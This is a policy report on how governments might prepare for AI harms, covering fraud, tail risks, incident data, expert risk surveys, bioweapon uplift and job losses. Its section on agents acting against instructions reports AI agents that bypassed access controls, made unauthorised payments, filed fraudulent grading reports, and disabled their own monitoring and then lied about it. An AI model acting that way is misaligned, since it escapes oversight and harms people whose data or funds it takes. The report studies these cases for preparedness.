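# Government Preparedness for AI: Likely Harms and Tail Scenarios

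## What are likely AI harms, tail scenarios and institutional resilience?

Government preparedness for artificial intelligence (AI) is the work that ministries, regulators and public agencies do in advance to limit harm from AI and to keep services running when harm occurs anyway. All of this work draws on one budget, so a government must decide how much to spend preparing for each kind of harm. It can fund unemployment support, which more people will need if AI takes over their paid work. It can also fund a response team for an AI emergency that may never come, such as an epidemic that someone caused with an AI system's help.

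A *likely harm* is a harm from AI that already occurs often, or whose cause and course experts understand well enough to expect it. Fraud with cloned voices is one, and so are faulty automated decisions. A *tail scenario* is an outcome of very large harm that people think improbable, or whose probability nobody can estimate well. The word "tail" refers to the thin end of a probability curve, where the rare and extreme outcomes lie. An AI-assisted pandemic belongs there, as does loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. (Official risk registers use another pair, acute and chronic, which concerns how fast a harm arrives.)

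The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides the risks of the most capable systems into those already causing documented harm and those that are more uncertain but could be severe. This creates what the report calls an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

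### Resilience in one public body

Bengio and colleagues define *resilience* as the ability of a system in society, such as an economy or a public service, to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. These four abilities are easier to tell apart in a single institution, such as an agency that pays unemployment benefit and uses an AI system to check claims. Its managers might discover that the system has rejected valid claims for three weeks, and that criminals have meanwhile used AI tools to submit thousands of false ones.

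An agency resists harm by acting beforehand to make it less likely or less severe, for instance by getting an outside audit of the system before it goes live or using identity checks that a forged document does not pass. It absorbs harm by continuing to pay people while the trouble lasts, which takes staff who can decide claims by hand. It recovers by reopening the rejected claims, paying the arrears and restoring damaged records from offline copies. It adapts by then changing how it works, say by requiring a caseworker's signature on every refusal. The four overlap in practice, because that caseworker also helps the agency resist the next error.

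Unemployment insurance is also an absorption measure for the labour market as a whole, because it supports workers between jobs. A benefits agency therefore has to withstand its own shocks while helping the country withstand job losses, and it could face both in the same month. It also depends on other systems. Even if all its computers work, it can't pay anyone when the banks' payment system is down. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues recall that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

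It is mostly unknown how much any of this helps against AI in particular. Bengio and colleagues list measures drawn largely from experience with older hazards, and found little concrete evidence that these measures are effective in an AI context.

*The Rise of Resilience* (Boin, Comfort and Demchak, 2010), an overview of the idea in crisis management, describes a dispute over whether resilience concerns only rare, devastating events or routine disturbances as well. On the narrow reading, an agency that copes with fraud every week is doing ordinary work, which doesn't count as resilience. Boin, Comfort and Demchak warn that the broad reading makes the term a "sloppy synonym for flexibility". They settle on disturbances that people inside the system regard as outside the normal and expected range. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition has no such threshold, so it is more useful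 for comparing frequent harms with rare ones.

### How probable, and how well understood

How likely a harm is and how well people understand it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. AI harms include every combination of likely or unlikely and well or poorly understood.

Fraud is probable and fairly well understood. Criminals already use AI to write convincing messages and imitate voices, and banks know how these scams usually unfold. But Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on prevalence and severity are limited, so experts understand how the fraud works much better than they understand its total scale.

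An AI-assisted attack that cuts off a city's electricity is unlikely for any one city in any one year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers working without AI have already disabled electrical grids in Ukrainian cities. AI may be raising the probability of such an attack, but it does not much change the effects of a blackout. Planners already know that hospitals need backup power and that engineers should rehearse restarting the grid.

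Labour displacement, the loss of jobs or hours because AI does work that people were paid to do, is probable but poorly understood. That some will occur is among the safest forecasts in this field, because employers will often buy a task from software when that is cheaper. Its scale is harder to predict because it depends on how fast firms adopt AI, which tasks they hand over, and whether cheaper output raises demand for the workers who remain. A benefits agency that knows only that displacement is "likely" cannot tell how many more caseworkers to train.

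Loss of control is poorly understood, and many people think it improbable, though others dispute this. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual version in which nobody intends harm. Institutions hand more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, the systems produce work that humans cannot check unaided, and the institutions then bring in AI auditors to check it. Eventually, no person can overrule the result. There are too few past cases to estimate how often this happens, so the definition of a tail scenario has to include outcomes with no good probability estimate.

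The labels "likely harm" and "tail scenario" sort harms mainly by probability, but what a government can usefully do about a harm depends at least as much on how well it is understood.

### Expected loss and deep uncertainty

The standard way to compare a frequent harm with a rare one is *expected loss*: the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, usually per year. Suppose, with invented figures, that fraud is certain to cost £50 million every year, and that a disaster costing £50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year. The two come out equal:

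1 × £50 million = 0.001 × £50 billion = £50 million a year

If the disaster's true probability is one in a hundred, its expected loss rises to £500 million a year, ten times that of the fraud. If it is one in ten thousand, the expected loss falls to £5 million, a tenth of the fraud's. For river floods, a century of records can narrow the range of plausible probabilities. No comparable record exists for advanced AI, so the ranking of the two harms depends almost entirely on which estimate the planner happens to pick.

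The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. As the sociologist James Short (1990) summarises it in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, people can calculate risks and therefore insure against them, whereas under uncertainty they must decide without such a calculation. The modern term *deep uncertainty* describes situations in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, adds disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Loss of control over AI involves all three disagreements. Researchers differ on whether it would happen suddenly or through gradual delegation, on how probable either course is, and presumably on how bad it would be to live under machines that governed competently and could not be dismissed.

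According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), planners who treat one forecast as settled under such conditions tend to go wrong in one of two ways. Either the parties never agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they agree and the plan fails when events turn out differently. The usual remedy is to test measures against many possible futures and keep the ones that work in most of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) adds a second criterion, low-cost protection against the most severe futures.

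### Prevention, response and recovery

Measures also differ by when they act. Boin and colleagues set out the four-phase model that disaster planners commonly use. Prevention aims to stop the harm, typically by regulating and inspecting known risks, and they group it with efforts to reduce a hazard's severity. Preparation puts trained people, facilities and lines of authority in place. Response begins once the event is under way, when officials have to contain it without knowing its cause, and often without knowing which of them should decide. Recovery restores services and includes the inquiry afterwards, where the parties argue over blame as well as lessons. The phases depend on one another, since a government cannot assemble a response team during an emergency if it paid for no training beforehand.

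Mengesha argues that work on the most advanced AI focuses on prevention, such as testing what models can do and setting conditions for their release, and neglects the ability to coordinate a response when prevention fails. Even very good prevention will sometimes fail. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts. Mengesha's argument is about where additional effort would achieve most, not that prevention matters less. For risks to human survival, preventive spending still dominates the expected-value calculation.

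Bernardi and colleagues urge governments to complement controls on AI systems with what they call *adaptation*. They describe harm as developing in stages. Developers build a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Interventions at the first two stages change which AI systems exist and who can get them. Adaptation takes the available systems and access to them as given and acts on the later stages. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to sensitive files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so a thief gains less (remedy).

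They model their approach on climate policy, in which some measures cut emissions and others, such as flood defences, limit the damage from warming that happens anyway. They give several reasons why controlling AI systems will not be enough. One is that a given capability gets cheaper to build, so more people can build it and a government would have to supervise ever smaller developers. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Safeguards also fail or get removed, and restrictions block good uses along with bad ones, since a model that refuses questions about viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

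Adaptation covers both likely harms and tail scenarios. Bernardi and colleagues say that compensation could in principle leave people who lose their jobs to AI better off financially than before. They also warn that a major labour disruption would be harder to deal with once it had produced mass discontent and instability than in the first stages of automation. But they offer their examples as illustrations and do not claim that the measures are worth their cost.

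### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky examined when to prevent a danger and when to rely on coping with it in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Its chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* describes anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by banning a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, such as an industry's ability to invent new drugs for new diseases. This definition of resilience is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report* because it leaves out most of what "resist" covers there.

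Wildavsky thought resilience the better strategy in most cases and allowed exceptions only under strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". Short reads him as preferring anticipation only where planners can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If they can do only one of these, Wildavsky still leaned towards resilience, because a mistaken precaution can do harm and uses up money that would have helped with something else. He and Adam Wildavsky wrote in an Econlib article on risk that resilience needs general resources, such as organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth and communication, which people can use to deal with problems they did not foresee.

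In a letter written just after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, described the choice between anticipation and resilience as one of balance. Relying on resilience alone would overload a society's capacity to respond, so it should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the others as they come. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had already argued that the strongest case for anticipation is a difficulty from which a society could not recover. But they also noted that the disasters people can imagine are potentially limitless, and that preparing for each of them could exhaust the budget.

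Short found the preference for resilience questionable and possibly dangerous. Wildavsky counted total benefits and said little about who is harmed by errors. When a benefits agency learns by trial and error, its errors harm the claimants it wrongly refuses. Short, thinking of the natural environment, also objected that some damage may pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, was more favorable and proposed a simpler rule: anticipation suits familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, a general capacity to respond may be cheaper for unfamiliar ones, and good risk management uses both.

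That rule gives little help when a technology is unfamiliar and its failures could be catastrophic, as in the worst AI scenarios. Wildavsky's method suits fraud against a benefits agency, because each failure is small and the agency can correct itself afterward. With an engineered pandemic, a government may get only one trial. Wildavsky's own writings support building general capacity for such an event because it is poorly understood, but they also support trying to prevent it because the damage may be irreversible.

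## Which AI harms are frequent now, and how likely are the extreme ones?

The most carefully checked count of AI harms comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Its editors logged 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, and the yearly figure stayed below 100 until 2022. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, relies mainly on this archive because people review every entry. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that uses software to gather news stories in several languages. It picked up a record 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average reached 326 a month.

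Both series rise steeply, but this does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. The OECD notes on its own site that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three quantities, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

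If the count doubles, any of the three may have changed. A government would respond differently in each case, since a system that has become more harmful needs fixing, while one that is just being used more may need only more supervision.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the first two quantities for one harm, chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it. From OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data, they estimated that people in the United States had about 4 million chatbot conversations on the subject in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in roughly 2.4 million of them in the first year and 4 million in the second. Bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7, but their share of these conversations fell from about 60% to about 33%. The estimate applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, so it could be well off. After allowing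 for such errors, the researchers estimated a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

Hardly any of this reaches the databases. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general commentary from the OECD's American entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. News outlets report deaths and lawsuits, but a bad answer that nobody complains about goes unrecorded.

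The counts also depend on what editors accept as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares definitions and finds that some cover only harm and near misses, while others include events that could cause harm. Even a single database can be very broad. In September 2026, the recent entries on the front page of one database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included a false note about drug use that an AI transcription tool had put in an Australian patient's medical record, and a police officer's use of a licence-plate camera system to track a woman, a crime in which AI played a small part. Some of that month's additions concerned events from 2022 and 2024, so totals for past years keep growing.

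*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls the published figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only of very serious ones. According to Mengesha and colleagues, by May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI incident reports, and New York's takes effect in 2027. The two American laws cover a handful of developers and do not make the reports public. The databases also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, so slow harms such as lost working hours barely appear.

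Surveying organisations directly avoids some of these problems. Stanford HAI reports that 8% of the organisations surveyed had an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. But among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. The survey left out China, and companies can only report incidents they have noticed. Still, the results suggest that incidents are increasing in organisations that already had them, and that these organisations are becoming less confident in their responses.

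### AI-enabled fraud

Fraud is probably the most common serious harm from AI, but the figures for it are less reliable because of the lack of systematic data that Bengio and colleagues noted. Stanford HAI describes a wave of scams in China in which criminals used deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos, to pose as the actor Jin Dong. Some fans sent money, and one woman nearly divorced her husband. In the United States, criminals made many clones of the website of the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics and collected shoppers' card details. A database may record a wave like this as one incident, however many victims it had.

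Mengesha and colleagues could not establish whether deepfake scams were becoming more or less harmful per attempt, because criminals don't disclose their attempts and most failures go unreported. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a rough proxy for the number of people targeted. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that the security company CrowdStrike observed an 89% rise in a year in attacks by adversaries who use AI. This is the nearest thing to a trend, but it covers many kinds of cyberattack and depends on what one company can see. A finance ministry can therefore be confident that AI-enabled fraud is frequent and will continue, but it can't yet give a defensible estimate of annual losses.

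### What 272 experts expect by 2030

There are almost no extreme harms to count, so researchers ask experts how likely they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent exercise of this kind. It is a Delphi study, meaning that experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may change their own. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior.

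The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, governments and organisations continue their current efforts but add no new measures against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

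Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The table gives results for five risks with large changes or high starting values.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI able to deceive, design weapons and so on) | 21.5% | 12% |
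| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against people's goals) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues think much of the reason why the risks persist is how markets are structured and income is distributed, which an AI company's safety team cannot change.

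The experts considered extreme harm from inequality and unemployment, normally classed as a likely harm, almost as probable as extreme harm from weapons and cyberattacks. They also gave the middle levels of harm a lot of probability for most risks. A single risk can therefore be almost certain to cause moderate harm and might also cause a disaster, so a planner who treats it only as a likely harm or only as a tail scenario will overlook the other possibility.

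### What counts as catastrophic

In the experts' estimates, harm counted as "catastrophic" if it met any one of several thresholds, including more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or global democratic collapse.

The financial threshold is low for a national economy. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so an AI-caused recession that cut output by 1% would cost about $300 billion, three times the threshold, and would qualify even if nobody died. The 11% for inequality and unemployment is therefore not an 11% chance of something comparable to an engineered pandemic.

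The scale was also ambiguous, because it paired the $100 billion figure with the words "Economic collapse to global economic collapse", which describe something much worse than a loss of that size. An expert who went by the words would have given a lower probability than one who went by the number. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match. They had originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, and raised it when people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

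The percentages are also averages of personal beliefs, which can hide disagreement. If 54 of the 66 experts on inequality and unemployment had answered 2% and the other 12 had answered 50%, the average would be about 11%, though nobody believed anything close to it. This example is invented, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level.

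The panel may also lean towards concern, because some experts volunteered, and people who choose to answer surveys about AI risk are perhaps more worried than colleagues who don't. The experts were selected for knowledge of the subject and had no record of accurate forecasting. The survey described the mitigations in one sentence, to avoid steering the answers, so each expert imagined a different set of policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore measures optimism about policy in general, not the effect of any particular law.

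Adding the 18 risks together also does not show that catastrophe is almost certain, because the categories overlap and one disaster could set off another. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs.

Given these objections, the results are mainly useful for comparing risks, and even that comparison is imprecise because the top risks have wide, overlapping margins of error. When everyone on the panel could choose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks, only 27% of experts picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

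### Why forecasting tournaments give much lower numbers

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the probability of precisely defined events and try to persuade one another. In one of these, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Karger and colleagues, 2023), estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi figure of 21.5% is about 60 times the top of that range.

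Most of the difference could come from the definition. Karger and colleagues counted only events that killed at least a tenth of humanity, around 800 million people, while the Delphi study counted events that killed at least a million. Every event that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, so the probability under the looser definition must be at least as high. How much higher depends on how quickly AI disasters become rarer as they get larger, which nobody knows.

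The tournament and Delphi estimates could both be right, because the probability of a disaster can depend heavily on how it is defined. In a simple model, the chance of an AI disaster killing more than *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −*a*. Lowering the threshold from 800 million deaths to 1 million multiplies the probability by 800 to the power *a*. If *a* is 0.5, the multiplier is about 28, and the tournament range becomes roughly 0.3% to 10%. If *a* is 0.25, the multiplier is only about 5, and the top of the range stays below 2%. The model covers only deaths, whereas the Delphi definition also counted financial losses and damage to democracy, which would raise the probability further.

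The estimates also come from different times. Karger and colleagues published in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, and the Delphi experts first answered in September 2025. The tournament's main figures are medians (the middle answer), whereas Saeri and colleagues report averages. In the invented panel above, the median would be 2% and the average 11%. The tournament also included "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. That could mean that specialists exaggerate the dangers of their own field, or that superforecasters underrate a danger with no precedent.

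Saeri and colleagues also say that their results agree with those of public forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose enough that an estimate of 11% would be compatible with a true value of about 1%. Governments treat a 1% risk very differently from an 11% risk, and no available evidence shows which figure is closer to the truth.

### AI agents that act against instructions

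A tail scenario can become a likely harm as incidents occur. A few years ago, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by browsing the web and running software) that knowingly overstepped their permissions were mostly hypothetical, discussed in papers about loss of control. By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own models, Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

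In one of these cases, which OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The question of whether this was ethical had appeared several times in its written reasoning. In another case, a model being tested made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. More recently, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

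Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The wallet payment took place on 26 June and came to light in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and that Australia's government did not learn of it until September. OpenAI also began publishing under a new disclosure framework in September, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). A jump in published cases in the autumn therefore partly reflects a change in what OpenAI chose to publish.

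Nineteen is also just one of several totals, and they differ enormously:

- *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a team that tests AI companies' models, has 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention. The team included only cases with enough detail to grade.
- The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, logged more than 300 reported incidents in July 2026, almost double the June number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The total for the year had reached 1,664 by late August, as the Chinese news site Sina reported in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).
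- The commentator Gary Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

Whichever total is used, agents that overstep their instructions are now a likely harm in the sense used here. A ministry that gives an agent access to its files should expect the agent to overstep its instructions eventually. Loss of control on a scale that threatens a country has not happened and remains a tail scenario.

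Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about the large case from the small ones. The small cases are worrying because their cause may be general. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, argued in an essay quoted by Forlini that when an automated grader misses an agent's cheating, it rewards the cheating, so the agent cheats more. More training could then make the problem worse, and the long delays before discovery leave little chance to correct it. But in none of the catalogue's 44 cases had an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught every one. The catalogue also judged that agents were far from able to keep themselves running against a determined effort to shut them down.

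That reassurance is based on models from early 2026, and part of it has already weakened. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Resisting a determined shutdown is much harder, and these cases don't show that agents can do it, but planners should check the date of any claim about what agents cannot do.

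### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

The trend in the evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That result is weak evidence that the models would actually provide this help, because most such tests ask a model questions about laboratory work, which is different from doing the work.

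In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do practical laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one with access to mid-2025 AI models and one with only the internet, and had them attempt a core set of biology tasks in a laboratory. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the whole set, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

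This is the best direct evidence against the idea that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a competent biologist, and it should lower estimates based only on written tests. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their success. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who may be the more realistic danger.

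Later models weaken the reassurance further. The AI company Anthropic has a lower risk threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden leap in ability before it happened.

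The trial measured what novices can achieve at a laboratory bench, but it used models that are now more than a year old. A company's decision to treat a model as dangerous is partly a precaution and doesn't measure this. An AI-assisted pandemic therefore remains a tail scenario whose probability is uncertain in both directions. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants, including some with basic training, would reduce that uncertainty more than another round of expert opinion.

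## How well could governments absorb job losses caused by AI?

No government has yet had to absorb mass job losses from AI. The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate was 2.4% among graduates aged 25 and over, many of whom do the kind of office work that AI handles well.

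The labour market is weaker than it looks from those rates. About 120,000 fewer people had jobs than a year earlier, and unemployment fell only because the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank by about a million. Few of these people seem to have given up on finding work, since only 328,000 Americans counted as "discouraged", meaning they believed there were no jobs for them. But payrolls grew by an average of only 67,000 a month over the year to October and barely changed in November. When employers add so few jobs, people looking for their first one struggle even if layoffs are rare.

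Employers also announced fewer layoffs, with 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, which was 160% more than a year earlier, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the count. In November, most of the companies citing AI were outside the technology industry.

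These numbers depend on what companies choose to tell the public. A company may credit AI for cuts that it would have made anyway, because "automation" sounds better to investors than "falling sales". Some of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. And American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, so even if AI caused every cut that companies blamed on it, those cuts would be a small share of all layoffs.

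Another method is to estimate how many jobs would exist if earlier trends had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have lasted.

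### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest signs of an AI effect on jobs are among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first released in August 2025) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, meaning how many of a job's tasks language models could do or speed up, and divides them into five groups. It then tracks employment by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

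Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the study's main result:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide displacement. Because the youngest group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, its losses barely affect the total.

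Employers in the sample are hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, rather than dismissing them more often. The rate at which young workers leave these jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much as in other jobs.

How much of this AI has caused is still in dispute. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves the difference to 9 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The job market for graduates may have been weak for a few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. The payroll data can't show which explanation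 is right.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) object to the timing. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. They also doubt that companies would have based hiring on such a new technology. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

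This objection is strong against the idea that AI started the slump, but weaker against the idea that AI has prolonged it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) points out that exposed young workers had roughly regained their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A US Census Bureau study, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to interest-rate policy. It finds that hiring of these workers dropped abruptly around ChatGPT's release, relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries. A drop that abrupt is a little hard to explain by AI too, since few businesses were using the tools yet.

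Studies of graduates seem to contradict one another. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined a national household survey for the summer of 2026, when many expected a surge in graduate unemployment. They found none, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau study, reports that initial employment was down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates from the most AI-exposed degree subjects.

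Both studies could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers recent graduates of all kinds, so a problem limited to a few subjects could fail to show up in the average. The studies also measure different things. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but earns less than she would have as a programmer, and the Census Bureau study attributes part of the fall in earnings to such moves into lower-paying sectors.

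The evidence on wages conflicts more sharply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted the number of young people they employ but not their base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, instead find that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Their paper, from the investment firm Apollo, uses occupation-level data that end in 2025 and could easily miss a change confined to 22-to-25-year-olds. The findings may also differ because some employers cut hiring while others held down pay.

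France shows a pattern similar to the American one. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, while total employment at companies that use AI heavily is about the same as elsewhere.

### Labour's share of income

Job counts can miss a shift of income from workers to owners. *Labour's share* is the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits, rather than the part that goes to profits, interest and rent. Finance ministries have good reason to track it because most governments tax wages more heavily and reliably than profits. If AI lets a company produce the same output with a smaller wage bill, tax receipts may fall even though the economy is no poorer.

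Edlich and Slok estimate that exposed workers lose about $28 billion a year in pay. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, this would lower labour's share of income by about a tenth of a percentage point, even if every dollar went to company owners. Ordinary changes, such as swings in corporate profits over the business cycle, move the share by more than that. A fall in the share is therefore weak evidence of an AI effect, and by the time AI had clearly lowered it, a government would already have lost a good deal of revenue.

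### Which workers could adjust

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) presents an index of *adaptive capacity*, meaning workers' ability to manage a move to another job if they lose theirs. Measures of exposure to AI don't capture this ability. The index combines characteristics that make such a move easier, such as savings and skills that other employers want. It covers 356 occupations, which together employ 95.9% of the US workforce.

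Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to go together because many exposed jobs are well-paid professional ones. A laid-off financial analyst, for example, can usually pay the rent while looking for another job.

Another 6.1 million people, 4.2% of the workforce studied, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adjust. They work mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. This is the most useful number in the study for a government with a limited budget, because it narrows 37 million people to a group small enough to help directly. A labour ministry could contact employers of clerical staff before any layoffs and find out which nearby jobs use the same skills.

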